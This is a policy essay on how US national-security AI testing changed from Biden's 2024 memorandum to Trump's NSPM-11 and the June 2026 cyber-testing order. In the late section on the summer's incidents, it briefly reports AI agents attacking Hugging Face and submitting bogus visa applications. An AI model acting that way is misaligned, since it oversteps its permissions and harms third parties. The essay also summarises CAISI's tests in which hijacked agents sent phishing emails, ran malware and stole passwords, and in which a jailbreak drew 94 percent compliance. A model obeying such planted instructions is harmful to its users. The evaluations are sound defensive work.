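Trump repealed Biden's 2023 order on his first day in office but left the memorandum in force for more than 16 months. The AI Safety Institute (AISI) also survived, under a new name. Defenders of the memorandum had expected a testing office tied to national security to outlive a change of government. By May 2026 the institute had testing agreements with five companies, up from two. But officials had dropped people's rights and autonomous AI from its published mission and given it the job of comparing American AI with China's.

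### Two deadlines before the inauguration

Biden was still president for only two of the 30 deadlines in the memorandum's public text.

| Due date | Dated tasks | Of these, safety testing and research | Main work due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 November and 8 December 2024 | 2 | 0 | Working group on purchasing; coordination group |
| 22 January 2025 | 3 | 0 | Meeting on visas; review of intelligence priorities; talent committee |
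| 21 February 2025 | 4 | 2 | NSA and Energy Department ready to test models |
| 23 March 2025 | 2 | 0 | Cybersecurity guidance; study of joint work with allies |
| 22 April 2025 | 10 | 5 | Two models tested; guidance for developers; departments' own rules |
| 22 May and 21 June 2025 | 3 | 2 | Plan for classified chemical and biological tests |
| 21 July 2025 | 4 | 3 | First annual reports to the president |
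| 24 October 2025 | 1 | 0 | Joint report on sharing AI systems |
| 17 April 2026 | 1 | 1 | Guidance on computer-based biology and chemistry |

Three tasks came due two days after Biden left, and all 13 tasks on safety testing and research fell to his successor.

The late signing explains part of this. Under the 2023 order, Biden's aides had until 26 July 2024 to submit a draft. If he had signed it that day, 11 of the tasks would have come due during his term, including the NSA's and the Energy Department's preparations for testing. The 10 tasks with 180-day deadlines, including AISI's first two model tests, would still have come due two days after his term ended.

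The people who wrote the memorandum therefore had no power to enforce it. Trump's aides could let a deadline pass quietly, because most of the reports were addressed to the president or to them.

Several people anticipated this. McKenzie (2024) pointed it out in *Biden Sets Priorities for Applications of AI to National Security* the day after the signing, as did Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center ended her comments in Just Security by calling it "the elephant in the room". She wrote that people would spend days poring over the memorandum and the Framework with "no certainty" that either would remain in force under a new president.

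Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute raised the same question in the Just Security collection and suggested which parts might last. Republicans mostly objected to the 2023 order because they thought it burdened companies, let agencies overreach and held back innovation. But he thought the two parties agreed that private companies should play the central role in developing AI, that the government should use AI for national security, and that people could misuse it. Voluntary tests for weapons risks fit all three points, and fit them much better than tests for discrimination do.

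After Trump won the election, LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that he could rescind the memorandum on his first day. It added that national security policy tends to change less between administrations than other policy, and that parts of the memorandum seemed consistent with his first-term approach.

### A memorandum without its parent order

*Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed on 20 January, revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the 2023 order on AI but not NSM-25. Trump instead told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda for harm to "national security, domestic resilience, and American values", and to recommend by 6 March which to rescind. Later that year Trump cancelled more of Biden's actions in an order reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).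 NSM-25 was evidently not among them, since it governed AI in national security until June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

Three days after taking office, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything officials had done under the 2023 order, and agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind any agency action that stood in the way of the new policy. The review probably covered the memorandum, because Biden had written it to fulfil section 4.8 of the 2023 order. Lawyers were unsure at first how much the repeal of the 2023 order would change, and the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* described its full effect as still under assessment.

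The repeal did not end the memorandum, because Section 4.8 had only told two aides to prepare a draft, and the memorandum took its force from Biden's signature. An agency head could withdraw the agency's own guidance but not a president's instruction. Officials therefore had an old instruction to test AI for safety and a newer one to remove obstacles to dominance. If the two had conflicted, most officials would presumably have followed the newer one, because they worked for the president who issued it.

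The repeal left parts of the memorandum dependent on an order that was no longer in force. The White House drafters had borrowed definitions from section 3 of the 2023 order, and they wanted AISI's guidance for developers to build on guidelines issued under it. The talent committee, due two days after the inauguration, was supposed to send a member to a task force the order had set up. These were nuisances more than legal obstacles, since officials could still look up the old definitions.

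The threat to the Framework was more serious. Trump gave the White House budget office (OMB) 60 days to revise its civilian AI rules, which the Framework was meant to match as closely as possible. He also told agencies to grant "all available exemptions" under any obstructive policy until they could withdraw it. If the reviewers had judged the Framework obstructive, a chief AI officer could have cited Trump's order to justify signing waivers.

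A president can ignore a predecessor's memorandum without rescinding it, so the memorandum's survival for 16 months under Trump is weak evidence that his administration supported it. The fate of the office that Biden had put in charge of testing is better evidence.

### AISI becomes CAISI

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security", and he promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. AISI, however, had no power to regulate anyone. The duties listed below his remarks were much closer to Biden's list.

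| Subject | The 2024 memorandum | CAISI's mission, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relations with AI companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for testing and research |
| Tests it leads | Unclassified | Unclassified |
| Dangers named | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous AI | Cyber attacks, biological and chemical weapons |
| People's rights | Included "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
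| Rivals' AI systems | Not mentioned | Abilities, adoption, hidden weaknesses and foreign influence |
| Other countries' rules | Left to the State Department | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |

The word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the old name. CAISI's guidelines were to improve the "security" of AI systems. But the list still included testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, which is AI safety under the memorandum's definition.

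Lutnick's list left out autonomous AI. This matters because he told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks", which sounds like a way to exclude dangers that nobody had yet seen. The list only gave examples, so CAISI could still test for autonomous AI, but it no longer had a public instruction to do so.

The testing office's new mission also included studying competition. Biden had asked his chief economic adviser to study how American AI companies compared with foreign ones, but in 2025 Lutnick told CAISI to assess "the state of international AI competition."

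Outsiders disagreed about what the change meant. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Eight months earlier, the group had asked Congress to make AISI permanent, so it had a reason to describe the outcome as a success. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a shift away from long-term risk reduction and public accountability, and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness "above all".

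MacKenzie's account fits the testing duties better, and Carvao's fits the additions. But Carvao exaggerates the change, because Biden's memorandum already gave preserving American advantages as the purpose of managing AI's risks. Lutnick made one of its existing aims dominant.

Trump repealed the previous administration's main AI order within hours of taking office, but his AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed the role of the testing office he had inherited, CAISI, and gave it new work. The plan directs CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It also directs CAISI to work with leading American developers, according to NIST's list of the office's announcements.

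The administration took a close interest in who ran CAISI. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve, but the Washington Post reported that officials had asked him to resign, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*.

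Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had worked on defence programmes at the White House, so he was a plausible choice for an office that tests for weapons risks. But companies give this office their unreleased models and depend on its technical judgement. Replacing a director before he had properly started can't have helped it look independent.

### More companies, less published

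On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Participation is voluntary, and Meta was not among the companies named.

NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the best evidence that the testing had grown. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, which allows a better test of what a model can do. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

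The 40 evaluations far exceed the two tests Biden had asked for in 180 days, but some may have come after release. The agreements cover tests both before and after release, and NIST doesn't say how many came before. The total also doesn't show whether AISI met Biden's deadline of 22 April 2025 for the second test. Even if half of the evaluations came after release, the office was still doing far more testing than it had managed under Biden.

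The public learned less about the testing. Under Biden, the government published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, but the entries on NIST's list up to May 2026 mention no similar report on an American model after he left. Secrecy is reasonable for an unreleased model, but it is harder to justify for general test results on a model already on sale.

The office did publish work on how to test AI, covering the statistics of evaluating language models and the difficulty of monitoring systems already in use. It also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the government, evaluate AI before purchase. The memorandum had not assigned AISI this practical use of testing.

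### Classified tests, annual reports and agency rules

What became of the tasks Biden gave to other agencies is less clear. The NSA and the Energy Department were supposed to be ready to run their tests by 21 February 2025. NIST's account of classified testing in 2026 shows that the arrangements existed by then. It doesn't show which agencies ran tests, which models they tested, or whether they were ready on time.

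Seven agencies were due to start sending the president annual reports on 21 July 2025 and to continue for at least five years. The reports had to describe what the agencies had done about every task, including those in the classified annex. The White House text did not require anyone to publish them, so an agency could have filed a thorough report, or none at all, without the public knowing.

Outsiders had a better chance of checking the rules that departments were supposed to write for their own use of AI. Biden wanted these rules to be unclassified and public "to the extent feasible and appropriate", and department heads to review them every year. But those department heads decided what was feasible, and they were also under Trump's order to remove obstacles to AI dominance.

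Biden's memorandum had asked AISI to develop or recommend ways to measure AI's abilities in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and this work continued after people stopped talking about the memorandum. By 2026 CAISI had tests in all four subjects, some of which it had built itself. Its most prominent public use of them was to evaluate Chinese models.

### The studies of Chinese models

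CAISI published three evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and May 2026.

| Published | Model | Abilities | Security and safeguards | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Yes | Hijacking and jailbreaks | Cost, propaganda, downloads |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Yes | None reported | Censorship, downloads |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | None reported | Cost, distance behind American models |

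The first has the most to do with safety. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. In one group of tests, CAISI gave AI agents a job and then exposed them to malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

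A company choosing a model would want to know this wherever the model came from. The jailbreak test measured the same thing AISI had tested on Claude in 2024, so part of the old work continued. But Lutnick introduced the study as proof that "American AI dominates", and NIST credited the Action Plan's directive for it. Other results had little to do with danger. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, and one American model cost 35 percent less to use at a similar level of performance.

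NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a narrower study of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, called the model the most capable from China at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, especially in cyber and mathematics. CAISI's scores are slightly more favorable than that summary. Kimi matched DeepSeek at 40 percent on one cyber benchmark but scored 50.5 percent to DeepSeek's 36.7 on the other. It also beat every American model in the comparison on one of the two mathematics tests. The evaluation also found that the model was heavily censored in Chinese, though much less so in English, and that few people had downloaded it.

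By May 2026 the main question was how far behind China was. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the gap at about eight months. CAISI gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumed that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. An extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would solve a task about 93 percent of the time if DeepSeek had an even chance at it.

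Most of that gap comes from three of the nine benchmarks. DeepSeek was within six points of GPT-5.5 on the five science and mathematics tests. It was far behind on cyber challenges (32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71), abstract reasoning puzzles (46 to 79), and a test of rewriting software in another programming language (44 to 78). CAISI built the software test itself and had not yet published a full description, so outsiders couldn't check it. But CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, and a developer can't have trained its model on the answers to a private test.

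CAISI also reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the finding that Lutnick had celebrated in September. The result was awkward for American companies, so reporting it is good evidence that the office was still measuring honestly, even though politicians had chosen what it should measure.

These studies can be defended as safety work. If a leading American model gains a dangerous ability, a freely downloadable Chinese model like DeepSeek V4 might have it about eight months later. Officials preparing for biological or cyber attacks need to know roughly how much time they have. The eight-month figure also matters to the argument that a national lead gives American developers time to be careful. In October 2024, Paul Scharre had discussed a lead of 18 to 24 months, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

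But a study designed for that purpose would have looked different. None of NIST's three summaries includes a result on whether the models help with biological or chemical weapons, and the one on DeepSeek V4 has nothing on safeguards. CAISI may have run such tests and kept the results secret for good reason. The findings it chose to publish were mostly about which country had the better, cheaper and more popular models.

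### How much credit the memorandum deserves

AISI might well have lasted without Biden's memorandum. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and industry groups wanted to keep it. In May 2026, NIST wrote that CAISI was industry's main contact in government "under the direction of Secretary Howard Lutnick", and cited the Action Plan as the source of the office's instructions. It didn't mention the memorandum, which had given AISI nearly the same role in nearly the same words.

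The memorandum's defenders can reasonably answer that officials rarely credit a predecessor from the other party, and that the taskforce AISI set up to carry out the memorandum was still bringing agencies together in 2026. What lasted also fits their theory that a link to national security would protect testing. The mission still included tests for cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons, but no longer included the work on discrimination, privacy and free expression, which had the weakest connection to national security.

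That protection had a drawback, because an office that owes its place to national security has to do whatever work the administration thinks national security requires. In 2025 that meant comparing American models with Chinese ones and resisting foreign regulation. Lutnick made these changes without a vote in Congress, and a later commerce secretary could change the mission again the same way.

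## The 2026 replacement and what it kept

On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance" and replaced it with the much shorter NSPM-11. The new memorandum keeps Biden's push to get AI into the military and intelligence agencies, and it still requires their systems to work reliably. It drops the tests of whether a new model could endanger the public, along with the Framework's list of banned uses. Three days earlier, Trump had ordered a separate voluntary scheme for testing new models before release, but only for their ability to carry out cyber attacks. Government testing of frontier models therefore continued, but it covered fewer risks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had a leading role.

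### What Trump ordered

Trump addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, but not to the Commerce Secretary, whose department houses CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute. Like the public text of Biden's memorandum, NSPM-11 doesn't name China, but in section 1 Trump promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

The White House text sets out four pillars. Adoption requires agencies to find missions where AI would help, remove unnecessary barriers, and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". Adaptation means starting with commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers, and developing AI internally where those are inadequate. Assurance covers testing and security, and requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Accountability bars agencies from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry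 out unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

NSPM-11 defines AI security but never uses the word "safety", which recurs throughout Biden's memorandum. It keeps some of the substance under other names. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. That is close to what researchers call alignment. In section 5(d), Trump told agencies to prioritise research on controllability and steerability. He went further on this point than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had left autonomous AI out of CAISI's public mission a year earlier.

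But steerability doesn't prevent malicious use or misapplication, which Biden's definition of safety also covered. A perfectly steerable model would follow harmful instructions too.

| | 2024 memorandum and Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Lead in safe AI, use it with safeguards, build global norms | Lasting advantage over all adversaries, under the chain of command |
| Testing before public release | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear and autonomous dangers | None; agencies test the systems they use |
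| Limits on government use | Nine bans and 12 safeguards for high-impact uses | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance; more detailed policy to follow |
| Waivers | Let an agency use a system without a safeguard | Let an agency keep a company that breaks the policy |
| International norms | A strategy for promoting them | None; a strategy for sharing findings on foreign AI with allies |
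| Oversight | Chief AI officers, governance boards, yearly inventories and reports | Commanders and agency heads; reporting rules left to the later policy |

NSPM-11 has 11 dated tasks, compared with 30 in Biden's memorandum. Two of the 11 are about testing and risk management of AI for national security work. Two more are about rules for using AI, one for autonomous weapons and one for national security systems generally.

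The waivers show how far the priorities changed. Biden's waivers excused an agency from a safeguard. Under NSPM-11, an agency head needs a waiver to keep working with a company that has repeatedly acted against Trump's policies. Both kinds last up to a year, but agencies now have 30 days to tell the White House about them instead of three.

The difference in limits is clearest for the watchlist tool. NSPM-11 requires it to be reliable and tested, but omits the Framework's requirement to check it for bias against particular groups. Trump left such details to a new governance policy, due within 90 days, which should match the budget office's civilian AI rules where appropriate. That policy could therefore have restored some of the old safeguards.

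NSPM-11 doesn't name the Framework, but "associated guidance" almost certainly includes it. If so, Trump also withdrew the published rule against removing humans from the president's nuclear decisions, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent rule. The Pentagon's 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop didn't depend on the Framework, so American practice may not have changed, but foreign governments could no longer point to the White House rule.

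Trump told the State Department to write a strategy for sharing intelligence findings with allies, in place of Biden's strategy on norms. The intelligence agencies have to study foreign AI products and foreign "AI governance and policies" that threaten American security or competitiveness. Other countries' AI rules thus appear in NSPM-11 mainly as a possible threat, although Trump's officials discussed AI with China later in the year.

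### "Ideological mandates"

In a fact sheet on the new memorandum, the White House said that NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption "with ideological mandates" and encouraged dangerous dependence on single vendors. It gave no examples of these mandates. The most likely targets are the rules on discrimination, since Biden had made agency heads accountable for discriminatory AI and the Framework required tests for bias. But Trump's ban on "ideological bias", a term NSPM-11 doesn't define, also regulates the values in a model.

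The timing weakens the complaint about slow adoption. The Framework's safeguards were not due until April 2025, when Trump was already president, and he left them in force for more than a year. In May 2026, while Biden's memorandum still applied, the Pentagon reached agreements, celebrated in the same fact sheet, to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. It might have moved faster without the memorandum, or paid little attention to it, so this doesn't prove that the rules caused no delay. But they evidently didn't prevent large-scale adoption. The complaint about single vendors has even less support in Biden's text, since he had told agencies to promote competition among contractors and make purchasing easier for newcomers.

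*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, a pair of essays by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations, was fairly favorable to NSPM-11. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who had praised Biden's rules in 2024, saw "more continuity than change" in policy for the national security agencies. He pointed to the requirement that humans stay accountable for what AI does, which experts from both parties had long supported. But he had doubts about the people in charge. He argued that a framework based on accountability works only if officials respect checks and balances, and that the White House had spent 18 months showing that it believed executive power had no limits.

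*Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) instead described a "decisive shift" from putting governance first to putting speed first. It agreed that Trump had kept the language on accountability and civil liberties, but noted that he had discarded layers of pre-deployment review. It also found no dedicated mechanism for enforcing the civil-liberties pillar. The new governance policy may provide one, because it has to include reporting requirements, but NSPM-11 doesn't specify what agencies must report.

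The digital rights group EPIC was harsher. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) called the references to rights "lip service", because agencies got little guidance on how to respect them and no replacement for the Framework's lists. EPIC also objected that parts of NSPM-11 refer to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", even though constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

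Horowitz is right about the principles and EPIC is right about the procedures, but I would give the procedures more weight. Under the Framework, even a secret waiver left a record that an inspector or a congressional committee could find. If no safeguard is required, there is nothing to waive and so no such record.

### No off switch for vendors

The most novel part of NSPM-11 concerns the companies that supply AI. In section 2(c), Trump told agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under section 3(b), agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This applies even when such a company is only a subcontractor.

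Nguyen and Horowitz tie these provisions to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop two contract terms that kept its model out of lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on using the model for "all lawful purposes", designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. A federal court later issued an injunction against the designation, according to the Fudan University analysis *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

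Vinh Nguyen, who had been the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that the dispute was about who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. The new rule gives control to the government but doesn't settle who decides what is lawful when a company and the Pentagon disagree. Nguyen wanted Congress to write the limits into law, including the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance.

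There is a good safety argument for the rule. A unit that relies on an AI system to detect incoming missiles could lose lives if a company switched it off during a battle, or if an enemy broke into the company and did the same. But the ability to withdraw a faulty model is one of the main protections a developer can offer. If OpenAI found that hackers could hijack a model the Pentagon was using, it would need approval before making a material change. Officials would probably agree quickly, but section 2(c) has no exception for urgent repairs. If the section is read literally, a company that runs the model on its own servers may also be unable to comply, because it can turn them off.

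The rule also weakens companies' ability to limit how agencies use their products. Biden's memorandum didn't require companies to set such limits, but it didn't punish them for trying. In June 2026, Trump removed most of the government's published limits on its own use of AI and, in the same document, threatened the contracts of companies that might impose their own limits.

Enforcement was never likely to be complete. The NSA kept using Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and the Fudan researchers think the waivers were partly designed for such cases. They saw a contradiction in requiring agencies to drop uncooperative companies while letting them keep the ones they need. They may be right, but Anthropic can also infer from the waivers that the government will tolerate some resistance from a company whose model is useful enough.

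### The order of 2 June

NSPM-11 does not cover testing models before their public release. Trump had already addressed that in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Fudan researchers link the order to Mythos Preview, which had shown in April how well a new model could find and exploit software weaknesses.

Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides after consulting White House advisers and CISA, the government's cyber defence agency. The decision depends on a classified test of the model's cyber abilities and a threshold for how dangerous those abilities are. If the model is covered, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose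 these partners, who could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in banks, hospitals or power grids before attackers have a model as capable.

The text allows this access at most 30 days before release to the trusted partners, so the public might have to wait longer. Press accounts often describe it simply as access 30 days before release. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

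| | 2024 memorandum, section 3.3 | Order of 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Cyber, biological, chemical, nuclear, autonomous | Cyber |
| Who leads | AI Safety Institute, with other agencies for classified tests | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| Commerce Department's role | Main contact for companies | Consulted through its standards agency, NIST |
| Which models | Frontier models whose developers agree | Models above a classified threshold whose developers agree |
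| After the test | Findings and advice to the developer; yearly summary for the president | Assessments shared "as appropriate" |
| Power to block a release | No | No |

The order assigns CAISI no task. BGR reports that even the consultation with the Commerce Secretary was added to the draft late. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new assessments might build on CAISI's existing evaluations. That would make sense, because CAISI's agreements with leading companies already allowed classified testing, according to NIST's announcement. The order doesn't cancel those agreements, so CAISI could keep testing for biological and chemical dangers that the new scheme leaves out.

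Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), overlooked CAISI's earlier tests of unreleased models when it called the order the administration's "first direct engagement" with evaluating frontier models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) had already described a sharp change in policy that month. The order added a role for the president and the security agencies in work that a small civilian office had been doing.

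It was less clear what officials would do with a model once they had it. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order gives no specifics on safety testing. Biden had told AISI to recommend ways of reducing a risk before release, whereas under Trump's order a company might learn only that its model was powerful enough to be covered.

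Within days, the administration used much stronger powers for another purpose. On 12 June, Lutnick told Anthropic that export controls applied to two of its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, everywhere outside the United States and to foreigners inside it. Anthropic then switched off access worldwide while it talked to the Commerce Department, according to the Fudan researchers, who cite Axios and Reuters. The department worried that Chinese or Russian military users would get the models. Biden had also used legal powers against rivals while keeping testing voluntary, but this time ordinary customers lost access as well.

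### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, and the White House said on 3 August that they had finished on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the cyber tests but not the framework. But the White House decided to share the framework's details only with participating companies, and it had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

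Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people briefed by the White House or the companies. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and that it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, officials must keep a model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Several offices take part in the review, so no single one is in charge.

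The framework excludes open models. This is a serious gap, because nobody can recall one after release, and Biden's memorandum had provided for testing them. The exclusion makes more sense as industrial policy, since American officials want other countries to use American open models instead of Chinese ones. A defender could also say that open models usually trail the best closed ones, so officials would already have seen similar abilities. That would help officials prepare, but they could still miss a problem peculiar to the open model.

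The Next Web called the combination of secret tests, undisclosed thresholds and a 30-day preview a "de facto gating mechanism". That overstates the order's effect on a company willing to refuse, because the order explicitly rules out licensing. The description is more accurate for a company that sells to the Pentagon, because of section 3(b) of NSPM-11.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, raised a narrower objection, that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its errors. Liu suggested that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, because these centres already work with the Pentagon and don't depend on AI companies for money. She also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because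 early access to a powerful model is valuable and companies can't tell how to qualify for it. Both proposals would restore some of Biden's arrangement, in which a technical body that was not a spy agency did the testing and published its methods. Adding an assessor would use up some of the 30 days, but Liu thought this was manageable.

### Did testing leave the security state?

The change involves two kinds of testing. NSPM-11 expands testing of systems for government use, with standard methods and a planned test range for national security work. The order of 2 June moves the lead on pre-release cyber tests from Commerce to the security agencies and the Treasury. Nguyen described the change as a move from testing by NIST, a civilian body, to testing "in-house" by the national security agencies. This is partly right, but it treats the two kinds of testing as one. Under Biden, agencies were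 also responsible for testing the AI they used, and the NSA already had orders to run classified cyber tests on new models.

So security agencies gained more control over testing, and testing for cyber attacks may have improved. The NSA knows more about real hacking than CAISI does, and its director has more influence in Washington. Defenders of Biden's memorandum had predicted that security concerns would keep testing going under a president who disliked regulation. They can't give the memorandum much credit for the continued testing, though, because the Fudan researchers' account suggests that Trump acted after Anthropic built a model with alarming abilities.

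The move weakened testing for dangers that don't resemble cyber attacks. Neither document of June 2026 orders tests of whether a model could help the public obtain biological or chemical weapons, or whether it would act against its developer's wishes. CAISI may still run such tests, but only under a mission that the Commerce Secretary can change. The Fudan researchers concluded that Trump was combining light regulation of industry with strong government control wherever national security was involved. Under that policy, a danger gets official attention if the security agencies consider it their responsibility. Biden's system tended to work the same way, but it also gave a civilian office the job of examining the other dangers.

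### The deadlines and the summer's incidents

Four of NSPM-11's tasks were due by 3 September and the other seven by 3 October. Unlike most of Biden's deadlines, these all fell while the president who set them was still in office. It is unclear how many of them his officials met. They could have finished several tasks without the public noticing, since one was a classified annex and the new testing methods have to be published only "where appropriate".

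Outsiders paid most attention to the update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, due by 3 September. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) had warned that it could radically change the American approach to warfare with AI, while Small Wars Journal expected looser rules for less dangerous systems but continued human control of lethal ones. Whether or not the new rules were ready, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon on 30 September to prepare a path to a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. His plan includes a new way of buying autonomous systems that emphasises rapid testing and fielding.

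AI agents caused trouble that the June order was poorly suited to prevent. Besides the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Under the framework, officials had encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing this late makes the government's results more relevant to the product customers will get, but a model could do harm during a company's own tests before any official had seen it.

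In the White House accord of 29 September, leading AI companies agreed to safety principles that Trump called "morally binding". The principles are voluntary, so the accord gave the government no new power to test the companies' models. Ten days later, Liu was still criticising the June scheme in its original form.

The larger response was a new body, the "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had decided that officials should call AI "super intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the force on 4 October. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. None is from the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects that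 include AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation.

The force's early work has focused more on incidents than on testing. Clayton said on 17 October that it was considering whether to require companies to report incidents, and its reported charter mentions security breaches, hacking and attempts to get round a system's safeguards. At its first meeting, the force set up committees on reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. A separate group of White House science advisers, led by David Sacks, will study the risks.

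A duty to report incidents would cover the stage of development that the 30-day preview misses. It would be compulsory, like the reporting duty in the 2023 order that Trump repealed. Clayton wanted the government to know about each step that companies took, but without "holding people back". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the force had no durable strategy backed by authority from Congress. Biden's testing programme had the same weakness, as does everything Trump has put in its place.
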